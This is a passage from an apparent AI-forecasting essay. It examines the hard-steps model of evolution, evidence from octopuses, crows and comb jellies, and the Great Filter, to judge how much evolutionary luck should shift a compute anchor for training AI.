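Take one hard step with an average wait of 100 billion years. The chance that it happens within 5 billion years is about 5/100, or 5%. If *k* hard steps must happen in order, with average waits *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₖ, then:

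chance of finishing all *k* steps within time *T* ≈ *T*^*k* / (*k*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ)

Each step contributes a factor of *T* divided by its average wait. The product of these factors is divided by *k*! because *k* events can happen in *k*! orders, only one of which is right. Doubling the time doubles the chance of finishing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of finishing five by 32. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes, and sometimes infer from the power of *T* how many rare mutations a cancer needs.

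If we look only at planets that finish every step before their habitable window, *W*, closes, the dates of the steps are distributed like *k* points placed at random on a timeline of length *W*. The average waits determine how few planets succeed, but they don't affect the distribution of the dates. The *k* points cut the timeline into *k* + 1 pieces, including the time left over after the last step, and each piece has the same average length, *W*/(*k* + 1).

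So on successful planets, all hard steps take about the same amount of time, whatever their difficulty, and the time left at the end is about as long as one step. Robin Hanson (1998) used this result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* to test ideas about the history of life.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, illustrates it with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, each with ten numbers, so every extra dial makes a lock take ten times as long to open. The lock-picker almost always fails. The last column of the table shows the average times in the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour.

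| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | – | 14 minutes |

On average, the easy locks take roughly their usual time, and the two hardest take 14 minutes each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The times vary widely from one success to the next, with a standard deviation of at least 76% of the mean.

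The result does not require a single path to intelligence. *New Hard Steps Results*, a later blog post by Hanson, describes how the mathematician David Aldous extended it to a branching tree of possible paths, in which the path taken at each branching depends on which of several processes happens first. Aldous also warned against relying too much on such simple models.

### How many hard steps there could have been

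The time left on Earth limits the number of hard steps. If *k* points fall at random on a timeline of length *W*, the chance that all of them fall at least *r* before the end is:

(1 − *r*/*W*)^*k*

This is the chance that a successful planet finishes as early as Earth did, where *r* is the habitable time we have left. If *r* is a fifth of *W*, the chance is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty and about 1 in 5 billion for a hundred (own calculation). Earth's timing is therefore strong evidence against the idea that human intelligence needed many separate strokes of luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more generally that the evolutionary evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but does not rule out that it is extremely hard to evolve.

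Carter thought Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left, so he concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress through many levels. His best guess was that many of those developments were unlikely but unnecessary. For instance, a civilisation could just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

Later climate models greatly shortened the estimated time left for complex life, because the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for it long before the Sun burns out. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the end of complex life 0.8 to 1.3 billion years from now. With less time left, estimates of the number of hard steps rose. Carter returned to the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007),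 and other estimates reviewed in the 2021 paper include a best fit of four and a 95% range that extends to twelve. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) assumes that Earth is habitable for 5 or 6 billion years in total, which allows three to six hard steps.

Some recent estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable are longer. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) estimate that the biosphere, or at least land plants, has 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. They draw partly on a 2024 paper in which Graham, Halevy and Abbot argue for a substantial extension. The table shows the effect, assuming that 4.5 billion years have passed so far (own calculation). The middle column is the number of hard steps for which the time left equals one average gap.

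| Habitable time left | Hard steps that fit best | Most hard steps with at least a 5% chance of finishing this early |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion years | 5.6 | 18 |
| 1.0 billion years | 4.5 | 14 |
| 1.3 billion years | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1.9 billion years | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5.5 billion years (the Sun's full lifetime) | 0.8 | 3 |

A longer window allows fewer hard steps, because it means we evolved with more time left. Both numbers fall by more than half if we use the longest recent estimate of the window instead of the shortest.

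### Hard steps since the first neurons

Most of this history is irrelevant to the evolutionary anchor, which begins with the first neurons about 600 million years ago. Five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years would be about 900 million years apart on average, which is longer than brains have existed.

There is a 44% chance that the last gap is 600 million years or less, a 10% chance that the last two gaps together fit into that time, and a 1% chance that the last three do (own calculation). The timing is therefore consistent with one hard step in the evolution of brains and possibly with two, but three would be surprising.

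The same reasoning applies with more force to the period since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. With the same five steps and the same window, the chance of a gap that short is about 0.5%:

1 − (1 − 0.006/5.5)^5 ≈ 0.005

If there was no hard step in this period, no such coincidence is needed, because easy steps can happen quickly. The short interval is therefore evidence against a hard step between apes and humans, by a factor of up to about 200. This conflicts with the usual lists of hard steps. Carter's two original suggestions were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain, and Mills and colleagues found that every list they surveyed includes the origin of our species.

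The calculation assumes that the step could begin only once the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees existed. If other animals could have taken it earlier, the wait started earlier too. A wait of 60 million years or less has a chance of about 5%, which is low but not extraordinary (own calculation). So the 6-million-year interval is strong evidence only against a hard step that had to start from an ape's brain. If evolving such a brain was the difficult part, the luck came before the split, and the interval is little evidence about it.

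### Why the number of steps is not enough

A forecaster who wants to correct the anchor needs to know how improbable the hard steps were, but cannot learn this from the dates. If the fifth lock in Hanson's example had fifty dials instead of five, the lock-picker would succeed far less often, but in the successful attempts that lock would still take about 14 minutes. Likewise, a hard step with a 1 in 100 chance and one with a 1 in 10^1000 chance lead to the same dates on the planets that complete them.

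Evolution could therefore have needed a great deal of luck even if it had only a few hard steps. In Carter's model, a single step is enough to make us the only civilisation in our galaxy if its average wait is 10 billion times the habitable window. Even Hard Intelligence could involve only one such step.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty anyway. Earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. They fixed the number of steps and estimated the average wait for each. Their four candidates are the origin of life, the first eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For their main four-step calculation they used these dates:

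- habitable conditions began 4.2 billion years ago;
- life appeared 3.8 billion years ago;
- eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago;
- sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago;
- intelligence appeared at about the present;
- the habitable window lasts 5.2 billion years in total.

Their prior, meaning the distribution of beliefs before seeing the dates, was flat on a logarithmic scale, so an average wait between 1 and 10 billion years was as likely as one between 10 and 100 billion. The shortest wait they allowed was about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was 10^10 billion years. For each combination of waits, they calculated how probable the observed dates would be, then corrected for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the steps finish while Earth is habitable.

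The table shows the probabilities they gave, before and after using the dates, to two claims about an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all the steps.

| Steps included | Chance is above 1 in 100: before | After | Chance is above 1 in 10^24: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 94% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 84% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 71% | 11% |

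The dates are strong evidence against quick steps in this model. If eukaryotes typically took a million years to evolve, a wait of 2 billion years would be almost impossible. The dates give no such evidence against slow steps, because once all the average waits are much longer than Earth's lifetime, making them even longer does not change the probability of the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that only the prior determines how much weight the longest waits get.

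The upper limit of 10^10 billion years therefore matters a great deal. For a three-step model, they calculate that a forecaster would have to lower it to about 40 billion years to assign even a 10% probability to the chance of success exceeding 10%. They consider such a low limit unreasonable because some steps may need a rare combination of many separate changes. If a step needs *N* particular yes-or-no features to occur together by chance, its probability is proportional to 2^−*N*, which quickly becomes tiny as *N* grows. One of their examples is language, which might have required a specific set of genetic variants that gave no advantage individually.

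This is a reason to allow very small probabilities, but not to set any particular minimum. Suppose intelligence was a hard step, and its average wait is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from a billion years up to their limit. The middle value is 10^5 billion years, which corresponds to about 5 OOM of luck. With a limit of 10^100 billion years, it would be about 50 OOM (own calculation). The dates rule out short average waits but don't help set the upper limit, which is the arbitrary maximum *N* from the SSA calculation expressed as a waiting time.

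The headline results also concern a different probability from the anchor's. They include the origins of life and of eukaryotes, which both came before neurons. The third step, sex, may be just as irrelevant to programmers. Only the last step clearly belongs to the period the anchor covers, and in the model the wait for it starts 1.2 billion years ago, before any animal had a brain.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version with later starting dates. It assumed that vertebrates on land could not evolve until oxygen had risen 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until those vertebrates appeared 0.34 billion years ago. Both steps then happened fairly soon after they became possible, which made fast steps much more plausible. But more than 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance, because the prior gave so much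 weight to extreme luck that short waits could not rule it out.

When they also tried SIA, the extremely slow rates disappeared, but they regard the rule as poorly understood and do not adopt it. The best observational evidence against a step being extremely rare would be a second, independent occurrence of it. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times. Learning whether intelligence has evolved repeatedly would therefore be more informative than dating any single step more exactly.

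### Waiting for oxygen

In a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues object to the first stage of Carter's argument. Carter saw no reason why intelligence would evolve late if it were easy to evolve, but geologists see several, because humans could not have lived on Earth for most of its history.

The best-studied example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, by which time about half of Earth's history had passed. It reached nearly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues compare these dates with what different organisms need:

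| Organism or activity | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level |
|---|---|
| First eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% |
| Animals | roughly 0.1–1%, but disputed |
| Long-term human settlement | 53–59% |
| Open fires | at least 88% |

By these figures, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues propose that each major development had a similar environmental window and happened without much luck once it opened, so humans arrived late because our window opened late. Temperature, nutrients and the amount of land may have mattered too.

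Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Biologists usually treat a single occurrence as a sign that something was unlikely, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

One possibility is that evidence of repeated origins has disappeared. Biologists long thought that the photosynthetic structures inside plant cells had arisen only once, when an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium. They then learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If relatives of *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

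The other explanation is that the first success prevents a second. A new kind of organism may fill all the available habitats, or change the environment so much that nothing similar can start again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. Modern humans may likewise have displaced other human species, such as the Neanderthals.

These explanations show that a step happening only once is weak evidence that it was hard, but they do not show that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model, and they accept that their alternative works only if the environmental changes were likely. If most planets with photosynthesis never accumulate oxygen, then the rise of oxygen was a geological hard step.

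This last question hardly matters for the anchor, because training an AI does not require an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If oxygen caused the delay, the dates are not evidence of luck in the evolution of brains. They might even mean that the anchor is slightly too high, because it counts some animals that lived while low oxygen was holding that evolution back. But oxygen was near its modern level for the last 400 of the 600 million years, so leaving out the earlier period would lower the estimate by only 0.2 OOM (own calculation).

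### Hanson's and Watson's replies

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied to an early version of the paper by Mills and colleagues. He grants that any one of the major developments could have been delayed until the environment was right, but objects that this does not explain the overall pattern. The gaps between the developments are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. The hard-step model predicts both facts, and he thinks the second would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

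The even spacing is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. In any one history the gaps should be quite irregular, and all four would be within a factor of three of each other only about 10% of the time (own calculation). Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose the candidates, in which case finding it in the list is little evidence for the model.

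The time left is better evidence because nobody chose it to fit the model, but it is only one observation. If we were equally likely to arrive at any time in a window of 5.5 billion years, we would have a billion years or less left 18% of the time (own calculation). That could too easily happen by chance to settle a dispute about how evolution works.

Watson takes a position between the two. He keeps hard steps but adds long delays after them, while the planet changes in response to what has evolved. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis appeared perhaps half a billion years before the Great Oxidation Event, because the oxygen first had to react with other chemicals at Earth's surface. Large animals appeared more than a billion years after eukaryotes. With these delays included, Watson finds that two or three hard steps fit best.

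A rough calculation shows why the number of hard steps falls. With 1 billion of the 5.5 billion years remaining and no delays, the best fit is 4.5 hard steps. If delays took up 1.5 billion years, the steps took only 3 billion, and the best fit is 3. If delays took up 2.5 billion years, the best fit is 2 (own calculation).

Watson's strongest candidates for hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes, and the origin of animals is a further possibility. The first two came more than a billion years before the first neurons. If they were the only hard steps, Earth was extremely lucky, but that luck has nothing to do with training AI. A forecaster could then accept that intelligent life is very rare and still leave the anchor at 1e41 FLOP.

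Astronomers may be able to test these views by examining the atmospheres of distant planets. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects to find planets like the early Earth, with life but little oxygen, and probably none like the modern Earth. The result would be a good test of whether photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, but it would not show whether brains are, since a planet can have plenty of oxygen and no animals.

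### One-chance steps

The hard-step model also leaves out what Hanson calls "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail quickly and permanently. He contrasts these with "try-try" steps, in which evolution keeps searching until it succeeds or the planet becomes uninhabitable. Hard steps are try-try steps with a very long average wait.

Suppose a planet passes a one-chance step with probability *q*. Its chance of producing intelligence in time *T* becomes:

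*q* × *T*^*k* / (*k*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ)

A smaller *q* makes success rarer on every planet but does not change when the successful planets succeed, because *q* does not depend on time. In the terms of *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a hard step adds nearly 1 to the exponent of *T*, and a one-chance step adds 0. So the tests based on the time left and on the gaps between steps cannot detect a one-chance step.

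The 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees cannot rule out a large one-chance step. Neither can the oxygen record, even if every major development followed promptly once conditions allowed. Hanson argues that if there were no hard steps, any great rarity of advanced life would have to come from large one-chance steps, and that Mills and colleagues do not suggest plausible candidates. They do mention that a planet's mass, composition or distance from its star might be one, but programmers do not have to repeat any of these.

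A one-chance step in the evolution of brains would matter much more. Suppose early nervous systems could have had any of a thousand basic layouts, only one of which could grow into a large and flexible brain. Whichever layout appeared first would spread through the oceans, and animals that had it would outcompete any newcomers. On most planets, animals would then soon reach a level of intelligence that they could never much exceed. On the one planet in a thousand that started with the right layout, the inhabitants would find an unremarkable fossil record, with no sign that they had been lucky.

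Mills and colleagues use competition to explain why some developments happened only once. The first lineage to achieve a development may have kept the others out, so a development that was unique on Earth may still have been easy. The same competition would make this kind of block possible, because on another planet a lineage with a worse design might have arrived first and kept out the better one. We cannot use dates to tell these cases apart, but a separate lineage that reached similar abilities with a different kind of brain would be evidence that evolution could reach them in more than one way.

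## Reading animal intelligence for signs of luck

Under SSA, facts that our existence did not depend on can still be evidence of how lucky Earth was. The intelligence of other animals is one such fact. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every ability our ancestors needed had to evolve once for us to exist, but none had to evolve again in a separate lineage. When an ability did evolve again, that is ordinary evidence that it was not extremely hard to evolve.

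Suppose that 30 lineages besides ours each had an independent chance *q* of evolving complex learning and tool use, and that three of them did. The probability of exactly three successes is 24% if *q* is 1 in 10, and about 0.0004% if *q* is 1 in 1,000. Three successes therefore favour the higher value by about 60,000 to 1 (own calculation). The calculation leaves out our own lineage because we could not have observed its failure. Most doubts about this kind of evidence concern independence, since the lineages may have succeeded for a shared reason.

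### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The earlier an animal's lineage split from ours, the more of brain evolution it repeated. The last column of the table gives the share of the evolutionary anchor's computation that came after each split, assuming Cotra's constant rate over 600 million years (own calculation).

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Observed behaviour | Share of the anchor after the split |
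|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | memory, visual communication, tool use | 93% |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals | 50% |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror | 17% |

The octopus is the most informative case. Its last common ancestor with humans, from which nematodes and earthworms also descend, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have.

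Crows come closer to apes in ability. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food from a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to catch insects, and they mislead other birds about where they have hidden food. Less of elephants' evolution was separate from ours, because their ancestors were already mammals when the two lineages split, but a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite judged elephants comparable to the great apes.

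Given these animals, evolution probably didn't need great luck to get from the first simple nervous systems to complex learning, memory and tool use. If it had, the octopus lineage would have needed similar luck a second time, which our existence didn't require. If *q* is 1 in 10, at least one of 30 lineages would succeed on 96% of planets, so this stage would add almost nothing to the luck factor, *L* (own calculation).

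Shulman thinks three explanations remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor. Getting from the level of a crow or an octopus to that of a human may instead take a hard step. Or the ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants benefited from the same piece of luck.

### How separately birds and mammals built their brains

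Crows would be weaker evidence if birds and mammals had inherited the important parts of their brains from a common ancestor, and biologists have argued for decades about whether they did. In mammals, the outer part of the forebrain (the pallium) consists mainly of layered sheets, including the neocortex, on which our most complex abilities depend. Birds have no neocortex, and most of their pallium consists of clusters of cells. Yet information follows a similar route in both. One group of neurons receives it from the senses, another combines it, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

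In February 2025, *Science* published three studies of the question. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) examined how the circuits develop. They used a chemical to mark newly formed neurons in chick and gecko embryos at early, middle and late stages, then checked where the marked neurons had settled.

The circuits form in a different order in birds and mice. In the main bird circuit, the neurons that receive sensory information form first. In mice, other neurons form before these, and the neurons that combine information form last. A second bird circuit follows neither order, since neurons formed at the same time end up in all three roles. The main bird circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and an area that handles smell. Geckos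 have one circuit that develops like a bird's and another that develops more like a mammal's, although the gecko result comes from only eight embryos per circuit.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons. A computer sorted the combined cells into groups by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, formed four groups, each with a substantial share of cells from both species. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons and carry the signal through the circuit, formed six groups, and in four of these more than 85% of the cells came from one species. The researchers conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design. One of them, Marco Grillo, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different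 developmental mechanisms* (2025).

The comparison with wings also fits because birds and bats both evolved their wings from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. The other two studies found more of this shared material. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, recorded gene activity in nearly 92,000 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Almost all 17 types of inhibitory neuron had a clear match in mice. So did several excitatory types in and around the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Most other excitatory neurons had diverged, but those in one bird region, the mesopallium, matched neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

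In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues examined enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when a cell uses a gene. They trained deep-learning models to recognise types of brain cell from these sequences in mice, humans and chickens, then tested the mouse and human models on chicken DNA. The models matched the supporting cells almost one to one. Excitatory neurons had diverged more than any other kind, but Hecker and colleagues found the same link between the mesopallium and the deep layers, and another between the upper layers and two other bird regions.

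The studies agree on most of the facts but differ partly over what counts as inheritance. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues treat a circuit as inherited only if it also develops in the same place and order. Zaremba and colleagues take the match between the mesopallium and the deep layers as a sign of common descent, while Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would call such cells convergent.

On either view, evolution seems to have assembled the full circuit more than once, so doing so probably did not take extraordinary luck. But both lineages started with the same inhibitory neurons and many of the same genetic controls, and any luck in acquiring those would have helped both. The evidence is also limited because the studies used chickens, not crows, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues examined circuits for processing sensory information, which is a very different task from bending a wire into a hook.

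### What the clever animals inherited

A shared inheritance can make a trait look easier to evolve than it was, as it does with eyes. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies evolved very different eyes in separate lineages. But all of these eyes detect light with proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes control how the eyes develop. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the common ancestor already had both the opsins and the genes. The many origins of eyes therefore show only that eyes evolve easily once opsins exist, and leave open how hard it was to evolve opsins in the first place.

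Intelligence may have depended on a similar inheritance. Suppose the wormlike ancestor had some obscure trait that gave each of its descendant lineages a 1 in 10 chance of becoming clever, and that without it the chance was zero. Every observer would then descend from an ancestor with the trait. The probability of finding three other clever lineages out of 30 would be 24% whether the trait appeared on every planet or on one in a trillion (own calculation), so we cannot infer how lucky the ancestor was from repeated success among its descendants.

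This possibility is harder to dismiss because octopuses, crows, elephants and humans all descend from that wormlike ancestor, while jellyfish and comb jellies, which had already branched off, have never evolved comparable intelligence. Both still have nerve nets, which *Revisiting nerve nets* describes as a regular mesh of neurons without the bundles and clusters that make up larger nervous systems. The wormlike ancestor may have had a better starting design. Alternatively, an animal that lives like a jellyfish may gain too little from a larger brain for one to evolve.

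The most obvious shared inheritance is the neuron itself. If neurons evolved only once, their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. A second origin would be strong evidence that it was not, and comb jellies are the only serious candidate. (Jellyfish do not qualify, because, according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, their neurons almost certainly share an origin with ours.)

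The case for a second origin of neurons depends partly on which animals branched off first. For over a century most biologists thought it was sponges, which have no neurons. In that case, neurons could have evolved once, in the ancestor of all other animals. In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 organisms and found that comb jellies had branched off before sponges. If so, either sponges lost the neurons of their ancestors, or comb jellies evolved neurons independently.

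Dozens of later analyses have given conflicting answers, according to Scientific American's *What were the first animals* (2026). The two branchings may have happened less than five million years apart, which left little time for distinctive genetic changes to accumulate. Much of the trace of those changes has disappeared over the following 600 million years. A 2021 analysis found that the answer can depend on which non-animals a researcher includes for comparison.

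In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared the positions of genes on chromosomes, which change less often than the genes' sequences. They found strong support for comb jellies branching first, though Richard Copley challenged the statistics in December 2025. In November 2025 Nicole King and Jacob Steenwyk published an analysis that cautiously favoured sponges. Dunn's group found technical errors in it, King and Steenwyk asked *Science* to retract it, and Dunn says the corrected data strongly favour comb jellies. The evidence now leans toward comb jellies, but it does not settle whether neurons evolved twice, because sponges may have lost theirs.

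The anatomy of comb jellies bears on that question more directly. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of a young comb jelly's nervous system. In most animals, neurons are separate cells that communicate across junctions called synapses. The five neurons they reconstructed from the comb jelly's nerve net shared one continuous membrane and had no synapses between them, although the net did have synapses with other kinds of cell. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that the resemblance to other nerve nets may be superficial, but they leave open whether neurons evolved once or twice. They studied only young animals of a single species.

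*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues for two origins with a longer list of differences. Comb jellies have an unusual type of synapse and their own signalling molecules, and they lack several that other animals share. The paper also suggests that the fused neurons are probably a later specialisation, which makes them poor evidence about the first neurons. But such differences could also have built up after a single origin, over more than half a billion years of separate evolution.

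Whether neurons evolved twice matters less to the anchor than to biology, since luck in their origin would raise the anchor only if artificial neurons leave out something important. A second origin would make that kind of luck less worrying, but it would not be evidence about the later step from nerve nets to brains, which comb jellies never took.

### The long pause under the dinosaurs

Animals on Earth share the planet's geological history and chance events, as well as common ancestors. One objection to the evidence from crows and elephants is based on the history of brain size. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with that expected for its body size. In some older fossil datasets, the highest quotients stagnated or even fell throughout the Mesozoic, the era of the dinosaurs, and began to rise only after the mass extinction that ended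 it 66 million years ago.

On this view, the dinosaurs or other Mesozoic animals hindered the evolution of intelligence. Intelligence could then evolve only after a disaster large enough to remove them but small enough to spare the lineages that could become intelligent. Crows, elephants and humans would all owe their intelligence to the same disaster, so crows and elephants would be weak evidence of how often intelligence evolves on other planets.

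The objection is right that finding other clever animals does not show that such disasters are common, because our existence guarantees that the disaster happened if we needed it. But the ancestors of crows, elephants and humans had all separated before the disaster, with the most recent split about 100 million years ago, so the three lineages evolved large brains independently afterwards. Only one of them had to succeed for us to exist, so the fact that all three did is still good evidence that large brains evolve readily once conditions allow.

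The fossil measure is also an imperfect guide to intelligence, because a skull preserves the size of a brain but not its number of neurons. Zaremba and colleagues note that researchers attribute the intelligence of birds partly to their high density of brain cells. Density or wiring could therefore have improved while brain size stayed the same.

Octopuses are a problem for the objection but do not refute it. Dinosaurs on land did not hold them back, and it is hard to see why the extinction should have affected life in the sea in just the same way. But soft bodies leave few fossils, so nobody can trace how octopus brains grew through the Mesozoic. Octopuses may also have become intelligent only after the extinction, or have kept other marine invertebrates from becoming intelligent.

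Even if the objection is correct, it gives only a weak reason to raise the anchor. Programmers who found that one kind of simulated animal was blocking progress could delete it. Shulman and Bostrom argue more generally that evolution can get stuck on a design that is better than its near neighbours but far from the best, and that human engineers could notice this and offer a smoother series of intelligence tests. The Mesozoic lasted about 186 million years, or 31% of the period that Cotra counts. If brains made no useful progress in that time, leaving it out would lower the anchor by 0.16 OOM (own calculation).

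### From crow to human

No animal outside our own lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so we have only one example of the last stage of its evolution. The intelligence of crows and octopuses may not have been a step toward it. Shulman and Bostrom compare these animals to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that do not easily extend to other tasks. An animal brain could be equally good at the problems its species faces and equally hard to adapt to others.

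The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that this step is hard. If the first such species usually prevents another, as humans may have done by displacing the Neanderthals, most civilisations will see no second one on their planet, however easy the step is.

They would probably be alone even without this effect. Suppose ten other lineages were each on course to reach human-level intelligence, with an average wait of 100 million years. The chance that at least one had done so in the roughly 300,000 years since modern humans appeared would be only about 3% (own calculation). So soon after the first success, a planet where the step is easy therefore looks almost the same as one where it is nearly impossible.

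Counting the clever lineages gives slightly better evidence. Suppose three lineages, including ours, have become about as clever as a dolphin so far, and 30 would do so before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If only one such lineage in a million goes on to human-level intelligence, then on the rare planets where one succeeds, it is equally likely to be any of the 30, so the chance that it is among the first three is 10%. If half of such lineages go on, the chance that at least one of the first three succeeds is 88%. Our early success would then favour an easy step to human-level intelligence over a hard one by about 9 to 1 (own calculation).

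This argument works even if each lineage gets only one chance, which dates alone could not reveal. It assumes that clever lineages will keep appearing at least as often as they have so far. It can also provide only limited evidence, because the chance of an early success in the example never falls below 10%, however improbable the step is. We therefore cannot use the count to distinguish a step with odds of 1 in a million from one with odds of 1 in 10^1000.

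Some of what other animals lack may lie outside the brain. Hands, a voice suited to speech and a highly social life may all have helped our ancestors build up knowledge over generations, and a dolphin could be very clever without being able to make a fire. If our ancestors got these traits by luck, that would not make AI harder to program. But Shulman and Bostrom note that most of the clever animals can handle tools, so a lack of hands cannot be the whole explanation. If other animals also lack something in the brain, programmers would have to find it, as evolution did.

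## Using the absence of visible aliens

Fossils and living animals come from a planet where intelligence evolved, so they are poor evidence of how often it fails to evolve. Astronomy gives us evidence about other planets. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and astronomers have found no sign of intelligence around any of them except the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved on planets like Earth, and some of the resulting civilisations spread between the stars, we would probably have noticed one.

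Robin Hanson calls the explanation for the absence of visible aliens the Great Filter, meaning all the obstacles between dead matter and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. Some obstacles are behind us, such as the origin of life and the evolution of brains. Others may be ahead, for instance if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves or travel between stars is impossible. If the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets and no other civilisation, a planet's chance of passing every obstacle is probably not much more than 1 in 10 billion. If the worst obstacles are behind us, Earth was lucky to get past them.

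The absence of visible aliens is evidence against intelligence being common by any route, not only the one our ancestors took. It therefore avoids an objection that Charles Lineweaver made to the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which a letter in Inference describes. Lineweaver accepts that Earth's transitions may have been improbable, but sees no reason to assume that evolution elsewhere goes through the same ones.

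Erdil uses the Great Filter to argue against the suggestion that good and bad luck cancel out, which would widen the anchor without moving its centre. If Earth had been unlucky, most similar planets would have produced intelligence more easily than Earth did, and the galaxy should be full of civilisations, but we see none. So if the whole Filter is behind us, evolution must have been very lucky at some point. Erdil adds that all of this luck could have been in an early step such as the origin of life, which programmers do not have to repeat.

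That concession weakens the argument considerably. Suppose life begins on one planet in 10^20, but human-level intelligence usually evolves within 100 million years of the first neurons. We would see no aliens, yet Earth would have been slower than usual in the only period that the anchor covers. The luck factor, *L*, could therefore be negative even though Earth was extremely lucky overall.

### A model of expanding civilisations

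In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson try to estimate how rare expanding civilisations are. They start from a puzzle about when humans appeared. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If intelligence needs six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is about a million times as likely to produce it (own calculation). So if planets around long-lived stars are suitable for life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, and we are strangely early.

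Their explanation is a deadline. Some civilisations expand quickly, last indefinitely and visibly change the regions they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, nobody new can evolve in an empty region, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived before then. The model has three parameters:

- **The birth rate of expanding civilisations.** Hanson and his co-authors assume that humanity has some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that today's date is typical of the dates when they begin. This fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.
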